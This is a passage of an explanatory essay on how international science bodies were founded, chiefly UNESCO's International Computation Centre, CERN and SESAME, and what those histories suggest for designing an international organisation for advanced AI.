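# How international science and technology organisations are founded, and what this means for an international body for advanced AI

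## How an international organisation comes into being

An intergovernmental organisation is a body whose members are states. Governments usually create one by treaty, and it can then own property, sign contracts and employ staff in its own name. A few, like the United Nations, deal with almost everything, but most have a narrower job, such as running a laboratory, inspecting nuclear sites or lending money. Their number has grown from a few dozen in the 1940s to many hundreds, according to the political scientist Tana Johnson ("The Making of Global Governance", in *Organizational Progeny*, 2014).

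Since 2023, people have proposed international organisations for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems and those expected to follow them. Three founders of the AI company OpenAI called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in spring 2023, and the UN Secretary-General soon backed the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). States have since agreed by treaty to create one AI organisation, WAICO, in Shanghai. Who founds such a body, and how, affects who belongs to it, who funds it and who can steer it.

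### From proposal to working organisation

The steps are easiest to see in the International Computation Centre, which went through all of them slowly. The Centre was a project of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. It was to be based in Rome, do research on computers, train specialists and run calculations for its member states, especially those with limited resources. The earliest UN resolution behind it dates from October 1946, and it opened in January 1962.

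Someone with standing among governments has to call the first meeting, and a proposal that no government or organisation will sponsor goes no further. The convenor usually also finds the seed money for early studies and travel. UNESCO had the standing but not much money. In August 1951, Canada's delegate pointed out that late payments by member states had left UNESCO's 1950 income 10 per cent short, according to the UN Economic and Social Council's *Official Records, Thirteenth Session, 517th Meeting* (1951).

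Experts then turn the idea into a design. The Centre ran into trouble at this stage, as the historian of technology Herbert Bruderer describes in *In Pursuit of an International Computation Center in Europe*. Harlow Shapley of Harvard sent UNESCO a project report in July 1949, and a UN committee under him favoured a mathematical institute in Amsterdam as the site. UNESCO invited bids anyway. Italy, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Denmark applied, each hoping for money for its own computing institute. Denmark dropped out to work with Sweden. Switzerland dropped out in autumn 1951 after the terms had worsened, and probably also to improve its chances of hosting CERN, the European physics laboratory then being planned. Herman Goldstine of Princeton recommended Italy, though he doubted that the Rome institute knew enough about modern electronic computers. He also reduced the planned research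 laboratory to a service centre.

Denmark and Switzerland did not sign the treaty. A competition to host an organisation attracts governments, but those that lose then have less reason to stay involved and help fund it.

An organisation's convention is the treaty that creates it and sets its purpose, organs, membership and finances. Governments also call such treaties "charters", "agreements" or "statutes", but the title normally has no overriding legal effect, as the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains. Negotiators first adopt the text, which fixes its wording. At a conference, adoption requires the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Talks can fail at this stage over where the organisation will be based, how voting will work or who will pay.

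Delegates met in Paris from 26 November to 6 December 1951, chose Rome as the centre's seat and signed the convention on the last day. The Dutch government printed the full text in its treaty series, the *Tractatenblad*, as *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Internationaal Rekencentrum* (1952). The convention restored research as a function equal to education and computation, despite Goldstine's advice. It set up organs that were standard for the period: an assembly with one vote per state, a council of six elected people, and a director whose staff could take no instructions from any government. UNESCO had seats in the assembly and on the council, and its Director-General was to call the first assembly and draw up the provisional agenda.

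Founding members, the states that take part from the start, can set terms for states that join later. Under one clause, the first assembly would fix every state's initial payment at between 100 and 125 per cent of the normal rate, whenever that state joined, so later members would have no vote on this payment.

A state that signs a treaty subject to ratification is not yet bound by it. Signing shows that the state is willing to continue the process and obliges it to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. A speech in support commits a state even less. In the August 1951 debate, Pakistan promised "all possible contributions" to a group of projects that included the Centre, and Iran announced its agreement to the plan. Neither is among the ten signatories that the Dutch government listed in November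 1952: Belgium, Egypt, Iraq, Israel, Italy, Japan, Liberia, Mexico, the Netherlands and Turkey. The United States, Britain and France are not on the list either.

Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty. "Acceptance" and "approval" have the same legal effect, as does "accession", by which a state joins a treaty that others have already negotiated and signed. In many countries the legislature votes first, and in this case the Dutch constitution required parliament's approval. Each state sends its consent to the treaty's custodian, called the depositary, which for the Centre was UNESCO's Director-General.

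The Centre nearly failed at this stage. The treaty would enter into force, or become binding, once ten states had joined. Ten had signed, all subject to ratification or acceptance, so if one refused, a new member would have to be found. There was no deadline, and by November 1952 only Japan had ratified. Italy and Belgium had followed by January 1957. That month, in *International Computation Centre* (1957), the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe asked its member governments to ratify "forthwith" and to help pay for a provisional establishment in the meantime.

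A provisional body is a temporary council or committee that plans and negotiates until the permanent organisation exists. CERN's founders set one up before signing their convention. The Centre's supporters did so late. Italy assisted a preparatory committee, and in September 1957, nearly six years after the Centre's convention was signed, UNESCO set up a provisional centre in Rome with the help of the Italian Institute of Higher Mathematics. A provisional body keeps the staff and the plans together, but it depends on voluntary funding, which can run out.

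The *Convention for the establishment of the International Computation Centre* (1951) entered into force on 28 November 1961, according to the treaty database of the Kingdom of the Netherlands. The database lists no entry into force for the Netherlands, which had bid unsuccessfully to host the centre, then signed the convention but apparently never ratified it.

The Centre still needed its first budget and staff. The treaty set each state's annual contribution at $2,000 to $20,000, depending on what it paid to UNESCO. Ten members paying the top rate would have brought in $200,000 a year, but the states in the top band were the least likely to be among them. Bruderer attributes the late opening to lack of money. Long before the Centre opened, Italy's research council had bought a British computer for the Rome institute, which ran it from December 1955. The Centre became the Intergovernmental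 Bureau for Informatics in the 1970s and closed in 1988, and Bruderer judges the project "largely a failure".

Some treaties take effect sooner. CERN began in the same years, also with UNESCO's help, and its convention was in force by 1954. But the Centre's founders planned around the computers of 1951, and by the time the plan was binding, the host had owned a computer for six years. For a technology that moves as fast as AI, a ratification rule with no margin and no deadline is a serious flaw.

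### Three things a parent may do

A parent organisation is an existing organisation that starts a new one. It can do this by convening the founding states, as UNESCO did for the Centre. Those states then make the treaty, and the parent's influence depends on the drafts it prepares and the seats it obtains.

An existing organisation can also create the new body by its own decision. The UN, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the World Health Organization (WHO) set up an International Computing Centre in Geneva, unrelated to the similarly named centre in Rome. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit (JIU, 1974) described it as a shared data-processing facility whose users split the cost. The centre was recommended in 1970 and existed from 1 January 1971, without any parliament having to ratify it. UNESCO also acted on its own authority in 1957, when it set up a smaller, provisional version of its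 planned centre after waiting years for states to complete the treaty.

An existing organisation can also house the new body. WHO provisionally housed the Geneva computing centre because it had space designed for a computer. The state or organisation that provides a seat, offices or legal cover is the host, and it need not be the parent. UNESCO was the Rome centre's parent and Italy was its host, and the treaty required a separate agreement with Italy on the privileges and immunities of the centre and its staff. Proposals for an AI body "under" an existing organisation often don't specify which of these roles that organisation would play, and an organisation that could fill one role may be unable to fill another.

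### How often organisations create organisations

Existing international organisations create new ones more often than states acting alone do. Shanks, Jacobson and Kaplan (1996), in *Inertia and change in the constellation of international governmental organizations, 1981–1992*, found in a census that a third of the organisations that existed in 1981 were defunct by 1992. New organisations slightly outnumbered the defunct ones, and most were created by other organisations rather than by governments. The legal scholar José Alvarez (2006), in *International Organizations*, cites figures for the same decade: traditional organisations created by treaty fell from 394 to 339, while "emanations" of other organisations rose from 669 to 808, or from 63 to 70 per cent of the total.

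Shanks and colleagues use "emanation" for an intergovernmental organisation that officials of an existing one helped to create. The *Yearbook of International Organizations*, the standard directory, uses the word for any offshoot of a person, place or body. Johnson therefore writes of "progeny" instead. She drew a random sample of 180 organisations from the *Yearbook*, excluding internal committees, and looked up how each began. Before 1945, states founded all of these organisations by themselves. Officials of existing organisations took part in about 40 per cent of foundings in 1945–1949, and in between 55 and 80 per cent in every decade since the 1950s. The figure for the whole sample is 65 per cent.

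"Took part" is a broad category. Johnson's scale has six levels: no role, supplying information, sponsoring conferences, negotiating at the invitation of states, drafting proposals for states to consider, and being the main creators. The 65 per cent includes organisations for which officials only supplied background papers. States also had some part in every founding in the sample, if only to approve what officials had prepared, so the figure does not mean that two thirds of organisations were founded by other organisations. Her examples cover the top three levels. Staff of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, negotiated the International Energy Agency with states that had invited them. UN officials drafted the proposals behind UNDP. Six agencies launched UNAIDS, the joint programme on HIV, largely by themselves.

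Johnson's larger claim is that the more international officials set the agenda while an organisation is being designed, the less control states have over it later. She calls this insulation. States exercise control through funding, oversight meetings, vetoes and delegations filled with their own officials. Her main case is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science. In 1985 officials at the UN Environment Programme wanted an international climate body, but the United States, the Soviet Union and many other states did not. The officials and their colleagues at the World Meteorological Organization held conferences, lobbied Washington and then set up their own advisory group without states. Governments could ignore or replace the group, but they could no longer keep climate change a domestic matter. By 1987 the Reagan administration was proposing the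 IPCC as a better alternative to the group, and it had to bargain over the design with the same officials. The two agencies pay part of the Panel's costs, so an American threat to withhold money has less force.

The statistics also support this. When officials designed an organisation with little or no input from states, the chance that states hold oversight meetings at least once a year falls by 46 percentage points, according to *Are states losing control to IOs?*, Joshua Busby's (2015) review of Johnson's book. Busby admires the research but doubts the conclusion. He argues that states that care enough can withhold funds from an organisation, take their business elsewhere or replace its leadership. His example is the Global Fund, which finances the fight against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. After audits found a modest diversion of money in 2011, its board, under American pressure, imposed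 a new general manager. The executive director resigned, and a former US official took over. In *The Agency of Multilateral Organizations*, Johnson (2016) accepts part of this argument, noting that wealthy states now earmark more of their voluntary payments and so regain some of the control they lost in the design. Insulating an organisation from states seems to make their interference harder without ruling it out.

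Two limits on the theory are important for AI. Johnson does not expect it to hold where state security is at stake, because states guard those negotiations, or where a small, capable and united group of states designs the organisation. Such a group created the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The US Treasury already had the technical practices, a few rich democracies adopted them, and officials of Interpol and the International Monetary Fund had essentially no role. Only about 13 per cent of Johnson's sample deals with security-type matters, so the limits hardly affect most organisations. They would probably apply to an agency that inspected advanced AI, but might not apply to a panel that summarised the science.

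### The jobs an AI body might do

What counts as a good founder therefore depends on the job. The Carnegie Endowment sorted the proposals into four functions (scientific assessment, norms and standards, access to benefits, and collective security) and expected several institutions with different members instead of one. A joint laboratory is not among the four, and verification is worth separating from security in general, because it needs inspectors and states willing to let them in. That makes five jobs:

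- Assess the science: collect and judge the evidence on what AI systems can do and what risks they carry, which takes credible scientists and a wide membership but fairly little money.
- Set standards: agree on common rules for building, testing and using AI, with the governments that regulate the main developers in the room.
- Verify compliance: check that states and companies keep to agreed limits, which no founder can arrange without the consent of the states that have the most advanced systems.
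- Run a joint laboratory: pool money, computers and researchers in a shared institution, for which a handful of committed governments and a willing host may be enough.
- Share access: give countries without advanced AI of their own the use of models, computing power and training, so that the founders must include somebody with something to share.

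## How UNESCO helped to found CERN, 1949–1954

UNESCO's computing centre opened ten years after governments signed its convention. In the same period, UNESCO helped to start CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics. CERN's convention entered into force less than three years after governments first met to discuss the project. Several proposals for a joint AI laboratory use CERN's name, so it matters how much of this speed came from UNESCO's method and how much from the circumstances of the time.

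The main first-hand source is *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (Kowarski, 1961). Lew Kowarski, a physicist, advised the project's first diplomatic supporter and later directed part of the planning, so he had good reason to admire the result. But his account reprints both founding agreements, with signatures, pledges and dates of ratification, so readers can check his memory and later histories against them.

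### From Lausanne to Florence

Physicists in Europe wanted particle accelerators, which drive charged particles to very high speeds and fire them at a target so that physicists can study the structure of matter. A new accelerator in California had been producing discoveries since about 1947, but around 1950 no European government seemed willing to pay for an equivalent. Politicians also wanted joint projects that would make European unity visible.

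Many of the people who brought the two groups together had met at the UN Atomic Energy Commission, where governments discussed international control of atomic energy from 1946. Scientists went there as experts and learned to work with diplomats. François de Rose represented France. In his memoir, *Origins*, de Rose (2004) recalls a warning from the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer that research would soon cost more than any single European country could afford, and that it would be unhealthy if Europe's scientists had to go to the United States or the Soviet Union to do it. Early in 1950 de Rose and the French atomic energy commissioner, Francis Perrin, toured Europe's research centres. They found support in Italy, Denmark and Switzerland, and less enthusiasm in some other capitals.

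The idea had become public in December 1949, at a European Cultural Conference in Lausanne. Raoul Dautry, who administered France's atomic energy commission and was a leader of the campaign for European unity, read out a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie. In it, de Broglie proposed a laboratory with more money than any national one, and cited the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris as a small precedent. The message did not mention nuclear physics, but Dautry raised the subject himself and told the delegates that no single country could bring Europe up to American standards in atomic research, according to Today in Science History's *An Atom Institute Urged for Europe*.

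Governments had still promised nothing, but that began to change in June 1950 at UNESCO's General Conference in Florence. Isidor Rabi, the American delegate and a Nobel laureate in physics, obtained a resolution there. The resolution, which did not mention physics or Europe, authorised UNESCO's Director-General to "assist and encourage" regional research centres in fields where one country's effort would not be enough, to survey needs, costs and sites, and to help draw up programmes.

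Rabi himself said he wanted a large instrument on the European continent, like those at several American universities. He thought UNESCO would need about $5,000 to select a site and obtain estimates, and he insisted that it not use its regular budget for building or upkeep, according to The New York Times' *An Atomic Center in Europe Is Urged* (1950). Some delegates guessed that the laboratory would cost more than $3 million. The British physicist George Thomson suggested funding it through the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Europe.

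### Auger's method

The resolution gave Pierre Auger, UNESCO's director of natural sciences, authority but hardly any money. He was unusually well placed to use that authority because he knew both the physicists and the officials they would have to persuade. *Cool heads in the cold war* (Petitjean, 2006) lists his earlier work: wartime nuclear research in Canada, the UN Atomic Energy Commission, a directorship at the French atomic energy commission, and the directorship of French higher education.

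The first funds came through another organisation, the European Cultural Centre, which had grown out of the Lausanne conference. In December 1950 it called a meeting in Geneva under the Swiss writer Denis de Rougemont. Auger attended, and the participants declared that Europe should build a large accelerator. Italy pledged money immediately, and France and Belgium followed, for a total of about $10,000.

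Auger then opened a special office at UNESCO with a secretary and one resident technical expert. Kowarski called his next step deliberately unorthodox. Organisers of a joint scientific body normally asked governments to appoint official experts, who spoke for their governments from the first meeting. Auger instead chose physicists who served in a personal capacity and reported to him, so they could argue about which machine to build without first getting instructions from home. To reduce the risk that governments would later disown the plan, he consulted widely and chose people who could describe the prevailing views in their countries. Edoardo Amaldi, the leading Italian supporter, helped him choose them.

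The consultants first met in May 1951, with eight countries represented. They proposed an accelerator "second to none in the world" and a smaller machine of a familiar type, which would give physicists something to use early on and keep them together during the harder project. They also advised setting up a provisional organisation to prepare plans and a budget covering six or seven years before asking governments for a laboratory. This preparation would take 12 to 18 months and cost $200,000 to $250,000. Every member state would receive the drawings and estimates free of charge, so a government that paid for the planning would get something for its money even if the laboratory was never built.

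British physicists believed they were ahead of the rest of Europe and found the project vague. The physicist Skinner called it one of those "high-flown and crazy ideas which emanate from UNESCO". Britain preferred a modest laboratory attached to Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. Petitjean reports that UNESCO's General Conference favoured Auger's plan in July 1951, but that the consultants kept discussing the Copenhagen plan as an alternative into the winter.

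In December 1951 UNESCO called governments to a conference in Paris, chaired by de Rose. By then the consultants had been working for seven months and could give the delegates a complete agenda. The conference backed a council to plan the large laboratory and proposed holding experiments in Copenhagen in the meantime.

### A small agreement first

A second conference, in Geneva, produced the agreement that created the provisional council on 15 February 1952. The council had eighteen months to study the technical, financial and legal problems of a laboratory and draft a convention for it. Each member had one vote, however much it paid, and UNESCO's Director-General could attend without a vote.

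The signature pages that Kowarski reprints show that nine countries signed that February: Denmark, France, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, West Germany and Yugoslavia. Belgium signed in April and Norway on 5 May. CERN's official timeline, *Origins*, lists eleven countries as signing in February.

The agreement would enter into force once five states had committed themselves and their contributions reached $100,000. This happened on 2 May, less than three months after the signing. Kowarski attributes this speed to the "relative insignificance" of the money, but the drafting also helped. West Germany, the Netherlands and Yugoslavia signed without reserving the right to ratify, so their signatures were binding at once and only two ratifications were needed. France and Sweden supplied them. The other signatories could take part in all the council's work while their legislatures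 deliberated. Belgium did not ratify until August 1953, and Norway and Greece took longer still. Kowarski lists no Italian ratification of this agreement, although an Italian, Amaldi, ran the provisional organisation as its Secretary-General.

The computing centre's founders met in Paris within weeks of the first CERN conference and went straight to a full convention, while CERN's founders began by asking for much less.

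Britain did not sign, but it took part as an observer and donated money. Kowarski says that in practice the difference between observers and members was never very noticeable. After Amaldi visited London in December 1952, the British government's research department began to take a more active interest. At the council's next meeting, the department's head, Ben Lockspeiser, took a leading part in drafting the permanent convention and dividing up the costs. Observer status allowed a sceptical government to help write the rules before it had agreed to anything. This would be risky if that government wanted the project to fail, but in this case it brought in one of the two largest contributors.

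### Machines, a site and a budget

At its first session, in May 1952, the council appointed the senior officers the consultants had suggested. Most worked part-time, and they and their deputies lived in seven countries. They divided the work among four groups. One designed the smaller accelerator and another the larger. Kowarski's group planned the site, buildings, workshops and administration. Bohr led a theory group in Copenhagen, which gave the supporters of the Copenhagen plan a real share in the project.

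The group for the large machine started with little more than the ambition to build the biggest in the world. In 1952 physicists at Brookhaven, a laboratory near New York that nine American universities had helped to set up, invented "strong focusing", a way of using magnets to keep the particle beam narrow. The Europeans had not yet ordered anything, so they could adopt it. They raised the energy they aimed to give each particle from at least 10 gigaelectronvolts to between 20 and 30. The convention later specified only a machine "above ten", which left the engineers free to go higher. Using the slow legal period for design, and setting a minimum in the treaty rather than a detailed design, is a better way to handle a fast-moving technology than the computing centre's approach.

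Four places bid for the laboratory: Copenhagen, Arnhem in the Netherlands, Longjumeau near Paris, and Geneva. Kowarski's group sent each the same questionnaire and compared the replies. The council chose Geneva on 6 October 1952, as Physics Today's *European Physics Laboratory* (1952) reported, and kept the theoretical work in Copenhagen for an expected three years. Unlike the losing bidders for the computing centre, Denmark, France and the Netherlands stayed in the project after losing. They still stood to gain the use of machines that they could not build alone.

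Geneva's neutrality was an attraction, but the British Foreign Office worried that such a strong link with the West would endanger that neutrality, according to a summary of John Krige's research by Dodis, the Swiss diplomatic archive. *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World*, by Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto, describes how a left-wing party in Geneva tried to stop the laboratory through a referendum. The canton's authorities campaigned for the project, and in June 1953 more than 70 per cent of voters supported it.

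The estimates rose as the plans became more detailed. The first seven-year budget, in October 1952, was 120 million Swiss francs, or $27.3 million. By March 1953 it was 130 million francs, a figure the council took note of without formally approving. Governments had by then paid for a year of planning, chosen a site and employed about 70 people, and they did not withdraw, even though the total was far above any figure mentioned at Florence. Starting small was good tactics, though a finance ministry might be more critical of it.

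### The convention and fifteen months of waiting

Twelve states, now including Britain, agreed the permanent convention in Paris on 1 July 1953. Nine signed at once, Switzerland followed later that month, and Denmark and Norway signed in December. The convention would enter into force once seven states had ratified it, provided they included Switzerland, as host, and together covered at least 75 per cent of the cost. The table, drawn from Kowarski's annexes, shows each state's pledge to the provisional council, its share of the permanent laboratory's costs up to 1956, and the date it ratified.

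| State | Pledge to the provisional council, 1952 | Share of costs to 1956 (per cent) | Ratified the convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Observer; made a gift | 23.84 | 30 December 1953 |
| Switzerland | 100,000 Swiss francs | 3.71 | 12 February 1954 |
| Denmark | Use of Bohr's institute | 2.48 | 5 April 1954 |
| Netherlands | $10,000 | 3.68 | 15 June 1954 |
| Greece | None listed | 0.97 | 7 July 1954 |
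| Sweden | 57,000 Swedish crowns | 4.98 | 15 July 1954 |
| Belgium | 1 million Belgian francs | 4.88 | 19 July 1954 |
| France | 25 million French francs | 23.84 | 29 September 1954 |
| West Germany | $35,000 | 17.70 | 29 September 1954 |
| Norway | Up to $5,000 | 1.79 | 4 October 1954 |
| Yugoslavia | $10,000 | 1.93 | 9 February 1955 |
| Italy | $25,000 | 10.20 | 24 February 1955 |

By 19 July 1954 seven states had ratified, including Switzerland, but they covered less than 45 per cent of the cost. France and West Germany ratified on the same day in September, bringing the total to 86 per cent. The rule prevented the laboratory from starting with many members and too little money. It also left some margin, because only Switzerland could block the convention alone, but if either Britain or France had refused, every other state except Greece would have had to ratify. Britain had been sceptical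 early on but was the first to ratify. Petitjean dates Britain's full involvement to 1954, which is late given that it signed in July 1953 and had ratified by the end of that year.

The wait for ratification lasted fifteen months. A supplementary agreement extended the provisional council, which would otherwise have expired in November 1953. Although the council was still formally a planning body, it hired staff, commissioned an architect and set up workshops at Geneva airport. Major excavation began at the Meyrin site on 17 May 1954, when only three states had ratified. Kowarski admits that all this would have been a "waste of money and effort" if ratification had failed. Young scientists left secure jobs for Geneva with only a moral commitment from the council.

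The financial risk was small. From May 1952 to September 1954 the provisional organisation spent about 3.7 million Swiss francs, under 3 per cent of the seven-year estimate. The permanent CERN therefore began with 120 staff, finished designs and a building site. The provisional council ceased to exist when the convention entered into force on 29 September 1954, and Amaldi alone was responsible for everything CERN owned until the permanent council met eight days later.

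### Close to atomic energy, but outside its secrecy

This would not have been possible in every branch of nuclear science. According to Kowarski, it was already clear at Lausanne that governments would pay for atomic energy but wanted to keep it secret and under national control. The physicists needed a subject close enough to atomic energy to attract funding but distant enough to avoid the secrecy. High-energy physics, the study of particles such as mesons with large accelerators, met both conditions. Kowarski adds that the founders expected success in this field to benefit national atomic programmes too.

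In spring 1950 a group of French physicists proposed a joint European organisation with both an accelerator and a nuclear reactor. Brookhaven, Rabi's model for collaboration among rival institutions, had both, but he wanted no reactor in Europe. Krige's *The “Problem of Evil” and Postwar Scientific Cooperation in Europe* records Rabi's later explanation that military and commercial interests in nuclear energy would have filled a joint project with rivalry. The Allies' occupation laws also denied German scientists access to reactors, so a laboratory with a reactor could not have included West Germany.

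Dautry thought a programme confined to particle physics was too narrow. *Blazing the Trail to CERN, 1949-54*, The Scientist's review of the official history, notes that the founders merged their different initiatives without settling such disagreements. CERN kept the word "nuclear" in its name and benefited from public enthusiasm for atomic energy while doing no work on it, as Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* points out.

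The convention then put the separation into law. CERN would have "no concern with work for military requirements" and would publish its results or otherwise make them available. Another clause let a member state withhold information if it judged that disclosure would harm its security. In the late 1940s high-energy physics was not yet a distinct field remote from weapons and industry, so the founders partly created the boundary they relied on. They could do so because an accelerator produced neither bomb fuel nor electricity for sale.

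### Did the founders shut out Eastern Europe?

Accounts differ on whether the countries of Eastern Europe chose not to attend the conference of December 1951 or were excluded from it. Kowarski writes that UNESCO invited all its European members and that "no response came from the countries of Eastern Europe". Petitjean writes that the organisers had explicitly excluded those countries since the Geneva meeting of December 1950.

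Membership of UNESCO explains part of the difference. The Soviet Union joined only in spring 1954, so an invitation to members would not have reached it. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia withdrew in December 1952 and returned in 1954, according to *United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (1954). They were still members when the invitations went out, so UNESCO could hardly have excluded them.

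Both statements may therefore be true. UNESCO had to invite every member as a formality, and by then Western European physicists had spent a year designing the project among themselves. In his message, de Broglie had already spoken of a European federation because the state of the world did not permit anything larger, and the scientists whose support Rabi claimed at Florence were Belgian, Dutch, French, Italian, Swiss and West German. Petitjean cites no document for the decision of December 1950, so it is uncertain how explicit the decision was, but there is little doubt that the planning was Western. Yugoslavia, the only communist founder, had broken with Moscow and was looking for closer ties with the West.

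In 1955 a Soviet delegation informally asked about joining CERN and was turned away. CERN had suspended admissions for at least two years, although French and Yugoslav physicists were encouraging Poland to consider membership. According to Hof and colleagues, this caused suspicion in Moscow. In 1956 the Soviet Union and its allies founded their own joint institute at Dubna.

### How far American aims drove the project

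Krige (2004), a historian of CERN, argues in *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* that the Florence resolution was also an act of American foreign policy. He notes that the State Department authorised it and that Rabi sat on the panel that wrote the department's May 1950 report on science and foreign relations. Some parts of his case are stronger than others.

The best-supported explanation concerns West Germany. The US government wanted the country back in Western Europe under arrangements that would restrain it, and France had just proposed, in the Schuman Plan, to put coal and steel production under joint control. Rabi named West Germany as a participant before it had joined UNESCO. A laboratory without a reactor allowed German physicists to return to research while keeping them away from weapons work. But none of CERN's first division leaders was German. Officials said the German candidates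 were not among the best, but Werner Heisenberg, who had signed the 1952 agreement for West Germany, did not believe them.

A further argument is that America would benefit from open research in Europe while its own physicists went back to weapons work on the hydrogen bomb. This is plausible, but much of the evidence is general remarks by American scientists and officials, few of which concern CERN. The claim about intelligence is weaker still. One reason given in the State Department report for valuing scientific exchange was that it let American scientists discreetly judge the abilities of colleagues in the Soviet Union and elsewhere. Krige concludes that CERN "could serve" this purpose, but that does not show that anyone founded it for that reason.

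Herwig Schopper, a former director-general of CERN, argued in a letter that the emphasis on Rabi gave Europeans too little credit (Schopper, 2005, *CERN's Early History Revisited*). He wrote that Rabi had essentially summed up two existing initiatives, one by physicists and one by de Rougemont's circle, and quoted Rabi's remark that after the resolution "I bowed out". Krige (2005), in *CERN's Early History Revisited*, replied that he wanted to show what Rabi and the State Department hoped to gain, not to assign credit. The two positions are compatible, since Europeans had the idea first and the United States had its own reasons to approve.

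American approval mattered because European physicists had feared that Washington would obstruct them. It came with two conditions, that CERN have no reactor and that it include West Germany, and both were met. After that, there is little sign of American involvement. Rabi asked the Marshall Plan office in Paris for money and got none. The United States did not join, and Europeans chose the machines, the site and the staff. The record of who paid and who decided does not support claims as strong as those of French communist newspapers, which said in 1953 that CERN would put European talent at America's service, or of a Soviet deputy minister, who said in 1955 that Washington had orchestrated it.

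### What UNESCO contributed, and what the period contributed

UNESCO had the standing to convene governments, which no group of physicists had. It also provided Auger, his office and meeting rooms, and the provisional council's first regulations. It held the early Swiss and Belgian contributions before the council existed and served as depositary for both agreements. The convention required CERN to cooperate with UNESCO but, unlike the computing centre's convention, gave UNESCO no seat on the governing council. The original idea, the scientific design and nearly all the money came from elsewhere.

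UNESCO's sponsorship alone cannot explain the outcome, because UNESCO also sponsored the computing centre. *Pierre Auger and the Founding of CERN* observes that of all the plans for international laboratories, only CERN came about quickly in the 1950s. It credits the American initiative, the demand from European physicists and Auger's connections. Kowarski emphasises methods that other founders could copy. CERN's founders named a huge and specific machine as their goal instead of a worthy general cause, scientists helped design the organisation at every stage, and modest work began before the legal work was finished.

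The circumstances would be much harder to copy. The physicists and diplomats already knew one another from the UN's atomic negotiations. Governments were also setting up the first institutions of a united Europe. Pestre (1984), in *L'organisation européenne pour la recherche nucléaire (CERN)*, counts this among the reasons for success, along with a group of scientific administrators who could deal with both physicists and diplomats. Nuclear physics had enormous prestige. Apart from Britain, no country in Western Europe could hope to build a leading accelerator alone, and no company had a product to protect. A joint laboratory for advanced AI would start at a time when companies already own the leading systems, and its research would be much closer to military and commercial uses.

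## SESAME: the CERN method among hostile neighbours

CERN's founding governments had been at war a few years earlier, but by 1951 they were at peace. SESAME is the test of whether UNESCO's method also works among governments still in conflict. The name stands for Synchrotron-light for Experimental Science and Applications in the Middle East. A synchrotron drives electrons round a ring, and the electrons give off intense light, from infrared to X-rays, as magnets bend their path. Researchers use the light to study the structure of proteins, battery materials and ancient papyri. SESAME's ring, in Jordan, is 133 metres around. About 60 synchrotrons exist, and SESAME is the only one in the Middle East.

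SESAME's members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Turkey. Iran does not recognise Israel, and Turkey and Cyprus have no diplomatic relations, as Middle East Eye noted when the laboratory opened in 2017.

Most of the history comes from people who ran the project. *SESAME* (Rungius, 2020), a case study for an EU research project, also draws on interviews and a visit, but its account of the early history comes mainly from Herwig Schopper and Chris Llewellyn Smith, the first two presidents of SESAME's Council. Both had previously been directors-general of CERN.

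### A second-hand machine

Abdus Salam, a Pakistani Nobel laureate in physics, promoted a light source for the region in the 1980s, without success. In 1995 scientists around CERN formed a committee for cooperation between Arab and Israeli scientists. Egyptian and Israeli officials backed the idea at a meeting in a Bedouin tent on the Red Sea, but the committee had no project.

In 1997, Berlin was about to replace an old synchrotron, BESSY I, and two accelerator physicists, Herman Winick of Stanford and Gustav-Adolf Voss of Hamburg, suggested giving the parts to the Middle East. Their first approach to the region met no interest, according to Rungius. That November, at a seminar in Turin, 31 scientists from Israel and Arab states took up the idea and formed a steering group under Schopper.

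Schopper insisted on copying CERN, which meant going to UNESCO. Its Director-General, Federico Mayor, invited governments from the Middle East and the Mediterranean to Paris in June 1999. There they set up an interim council like the one that had planned CERN. It had twelve members and committees for technology, science, training and finance.

Germany would donate the machine but not pay to take it apart, and it wanted the building cleared by the end of 1999. Dismantling the machine cost about $600,000. Russia and Sweden gave $200,000, and the rest came from Koïchiro Matsuura, Mayor's successor at UNESCO, who used money that the Japanese government had given him to spend as he saw fit. Some ambassadors complained that he had ignored UNESCO's procedures. Money from UNESCO, the parent organisation, saved the project at this point, but it depended on one official's discretion.

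### A site everyone could reach

The interim council's two main conditions were that the host admit scientists from all over the world, and that it provide the land and pay for the building. Seven members offered twelve sites. The Palestinian Authority could not afford the building, and Iran could not guarantee entry to everyone. Israel did not bid because it knew that people from many of the other members could not travel there.

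Jordan could admit everyone, but Schopper had trouble getting an offer from its government. He telephoned a former student who had become vice-president of a Jordanian university. A dinner at the former student's home led to an audience with King Abdullah II, who promised in writing to provide a site and a building. In April 2000 each member sent one representative to CERN with authority to decide. The representatives chose Jordan by secret ballot, so no government had to vote openly against a neighbour.

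Armenia, the runner-up in the contest to host SESAME, became an observer so that it could concentrate on its own synchrotron, as Physics Today's *Synchrotron partners take steps to open SESAME* reported. Egypt, Iran, Turkey and the Palestinian Authority also lost but stayed.

### Statutes and a neutral president

Schopper based the statutes on CERN's convention. The text, which appears in English and Japanese in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *中東における実験科学及び応用のための放射光国際センター(SESAME)規定*, has several features that suited hostile governments:

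- It refers to "Members", not "member states", because some members did not accept that others were states. The annex lists the "PLO for the benefit of the Palestinian Authority", wording that Schopper agreed by telephone with Yasser Arafat and a ministry in Jerusalem.
- A government joined by sending its acceptance to UNESCO's Director-General. It did not have to sign anything beside an adversary.
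- Each member has one vote, and so does UNESCO's representative, who has no equivalent on CERN's council. The budget, the director and most new members need a two-thirds majority, so no single government can block them.
- SESAME may not do classified military work or other secret research.

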